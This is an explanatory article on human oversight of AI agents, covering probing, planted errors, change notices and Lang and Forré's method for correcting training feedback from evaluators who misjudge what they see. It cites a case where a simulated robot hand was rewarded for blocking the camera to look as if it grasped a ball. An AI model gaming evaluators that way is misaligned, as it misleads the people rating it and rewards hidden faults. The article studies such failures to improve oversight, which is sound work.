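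**Probing** means giving the agent tasks chosen to reveal its limits. Eight of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study gave the agent requests without knowing whether it could complete them, or expected to learn its abilities that way over time. Probing is more useful when the overseer already knows the answer, because they can tell straight away whether the agent succeeded.

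Probing can be efficient if the overseer knows what to vary. Suppose Yue had suspected that inbox size mattered, copied her mail into test inboxes, and found that the agent kept her instruction with 100 messages but lost it with 12,800. By testing a size near the middle of the remaining range each time, measured in doublings, she could have narrowed the limit to within a factor of two in three more trials. This works only if the agent always keeps the instruction below the limit and always loses it above. If it lost the instruction half the time at a given size, a single success would mislead her, and she would have to repeat each trial.

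**Planted errors** can be used to estimate how much an overseer misses. Suppose a colleague hides 20 flaws in a month of the agent's work and Ruth catches 12 of them, or 60 per cent. She also finds six real flaws. If she catches real flaws at the same rate, there were about ten, so she missed about four. She could not have estimated this from her ordinary checks, because they reveal only the flaws she finds.

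The estimate will be too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. The colleague also has to remove every planted flaw before the code goes live, and tell Ruth which flaws were planted so she doesn't blame the agent for them. Planting errors without telling people the results may achieve little, since participants in the writing experiment noticed mistakes and still accepted some. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, but vigilance after a visible failure seems to fade quickly, so a company would probably have to keep planting errors.

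**Notices of model changes** are easy to send, but one that reads only "the model has been updated" gives Ruth little to act on. It might even make her see changes that aren't there, as students watching a robot arm did. A useful notice would list the kinds of task on which the update introduced new errors. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions of an AI's behaviour with each new version, but did not test this.

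Prompts that ask overseers to consider that they might be wrong should probably spell out the alternative, since Lehman and Veinott's method failed when people had to come up with their own "what if". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that future studies of agents try cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people stop and think before accepting an answer. Their list of assumptions already did a little of this. Participants liked it, and two people in the second study used it to find errors, but the display that included it in the third study did not increase the number of errors found. A more specific prompt might work better. For the aquarium task, it could read "What if the agent guessed this price?" and appear beside a link to the official price list.

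### Correcting for a mistaken evaluator

A developer could also leave an overseer's mistaken beliefs alone and allow for them when interpreting her feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out the mathematics of this idea for AI training. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters misjudge what they see, the training rewards the wrong behaviour.

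In a 2017 example they cite, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but looked as if it was holding the ball, so people gave it a good rating. Training then rewarded the hand for blocking the view. If the developers had known that people believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have applied the good rating to grasping instead.

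Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, such as whether a piece of code works and whether it has a security hole. They assume that the evaluator attaches a value to each feature and adds the values up:

her score = sum of (each feature as she believes it to be × its value to her)

true value = sum of (each feature as it really is × its value to her)

The developer knows the overseer's scores and has a model of her beliefs. The developer uses both to work out her values, then applies those values to what the agent really did.

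Suppose Ruth scores three changes. All of them work, but two have a security hole, and she notices only one of the holes.

| Change | Security hole? | Does Ruth think there is one? | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 4 |
| B | No | No | 4 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −6 |

A developer who used her scores for A and B but ignored her beliefs would conclude that she doesn't mind security holes. If the developer knew that she had missed the hole in A, he would conclude only that working code is worth 4 to her. The two scores don't show what a hole is worth to her, because she didn't think she was looking at one. Any value would fit, even a positive one, so training could end up rewarding security holes.

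Ruth saw that change C was working code with a hole and gave it −6, so a hole must be worth −10 to her. The developer can now correct the score for A from 4 to −6, even though Ruth never found out about its hole. This method requires Ruth to recognise some holes, but not all of them.

Ambiguity can remain even when she recognises a problem. Suppose that every time Ruth notices a hole, the code is also messy. Her scores then show how much the two faults matter to her together, but not how much each matters. To remove the ambiguity, the developer would need her to score something that she believes has only one of the two faults. In general, her scores are enough to remove the ambiguity if the real features of anything the agent might do can be written as a weighted sum of the combinations of features she believed she was scoring.

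The method also fails if the developer is wrong about what Ruth believes. A developer who had only A and B, and thought Ruth had seen the hole in A, would again conclude that she doesn't mind holes. If the developer also had C, the same features would be worth both 4 and −6, and that contradiction would at least show that something was wrong with the model.

Nobody can list everything an evaluator notices and cares about. Lang and Forré prove that a developer can instead use a richer set of features, provided that the evaluator's own features and beliefs can be derived from it. They propose taking these features from the internal activity of a large AI model, with a second version of the model standing in for the evaluator's more limited understanding. Developers might create this second version by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or training it further to do so,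 or they might use an earlier, less capable version. They describe this step as speculative and report no experiment.

Even if it worked, it would correct the agent's training but not Ruth's decisions. Her company would still be running change A, with its security hole, because she approved it. The developer would also need an accurate account of what she believed about each change, but her explanation, predictions and approvals each suggested a different view of her agent.
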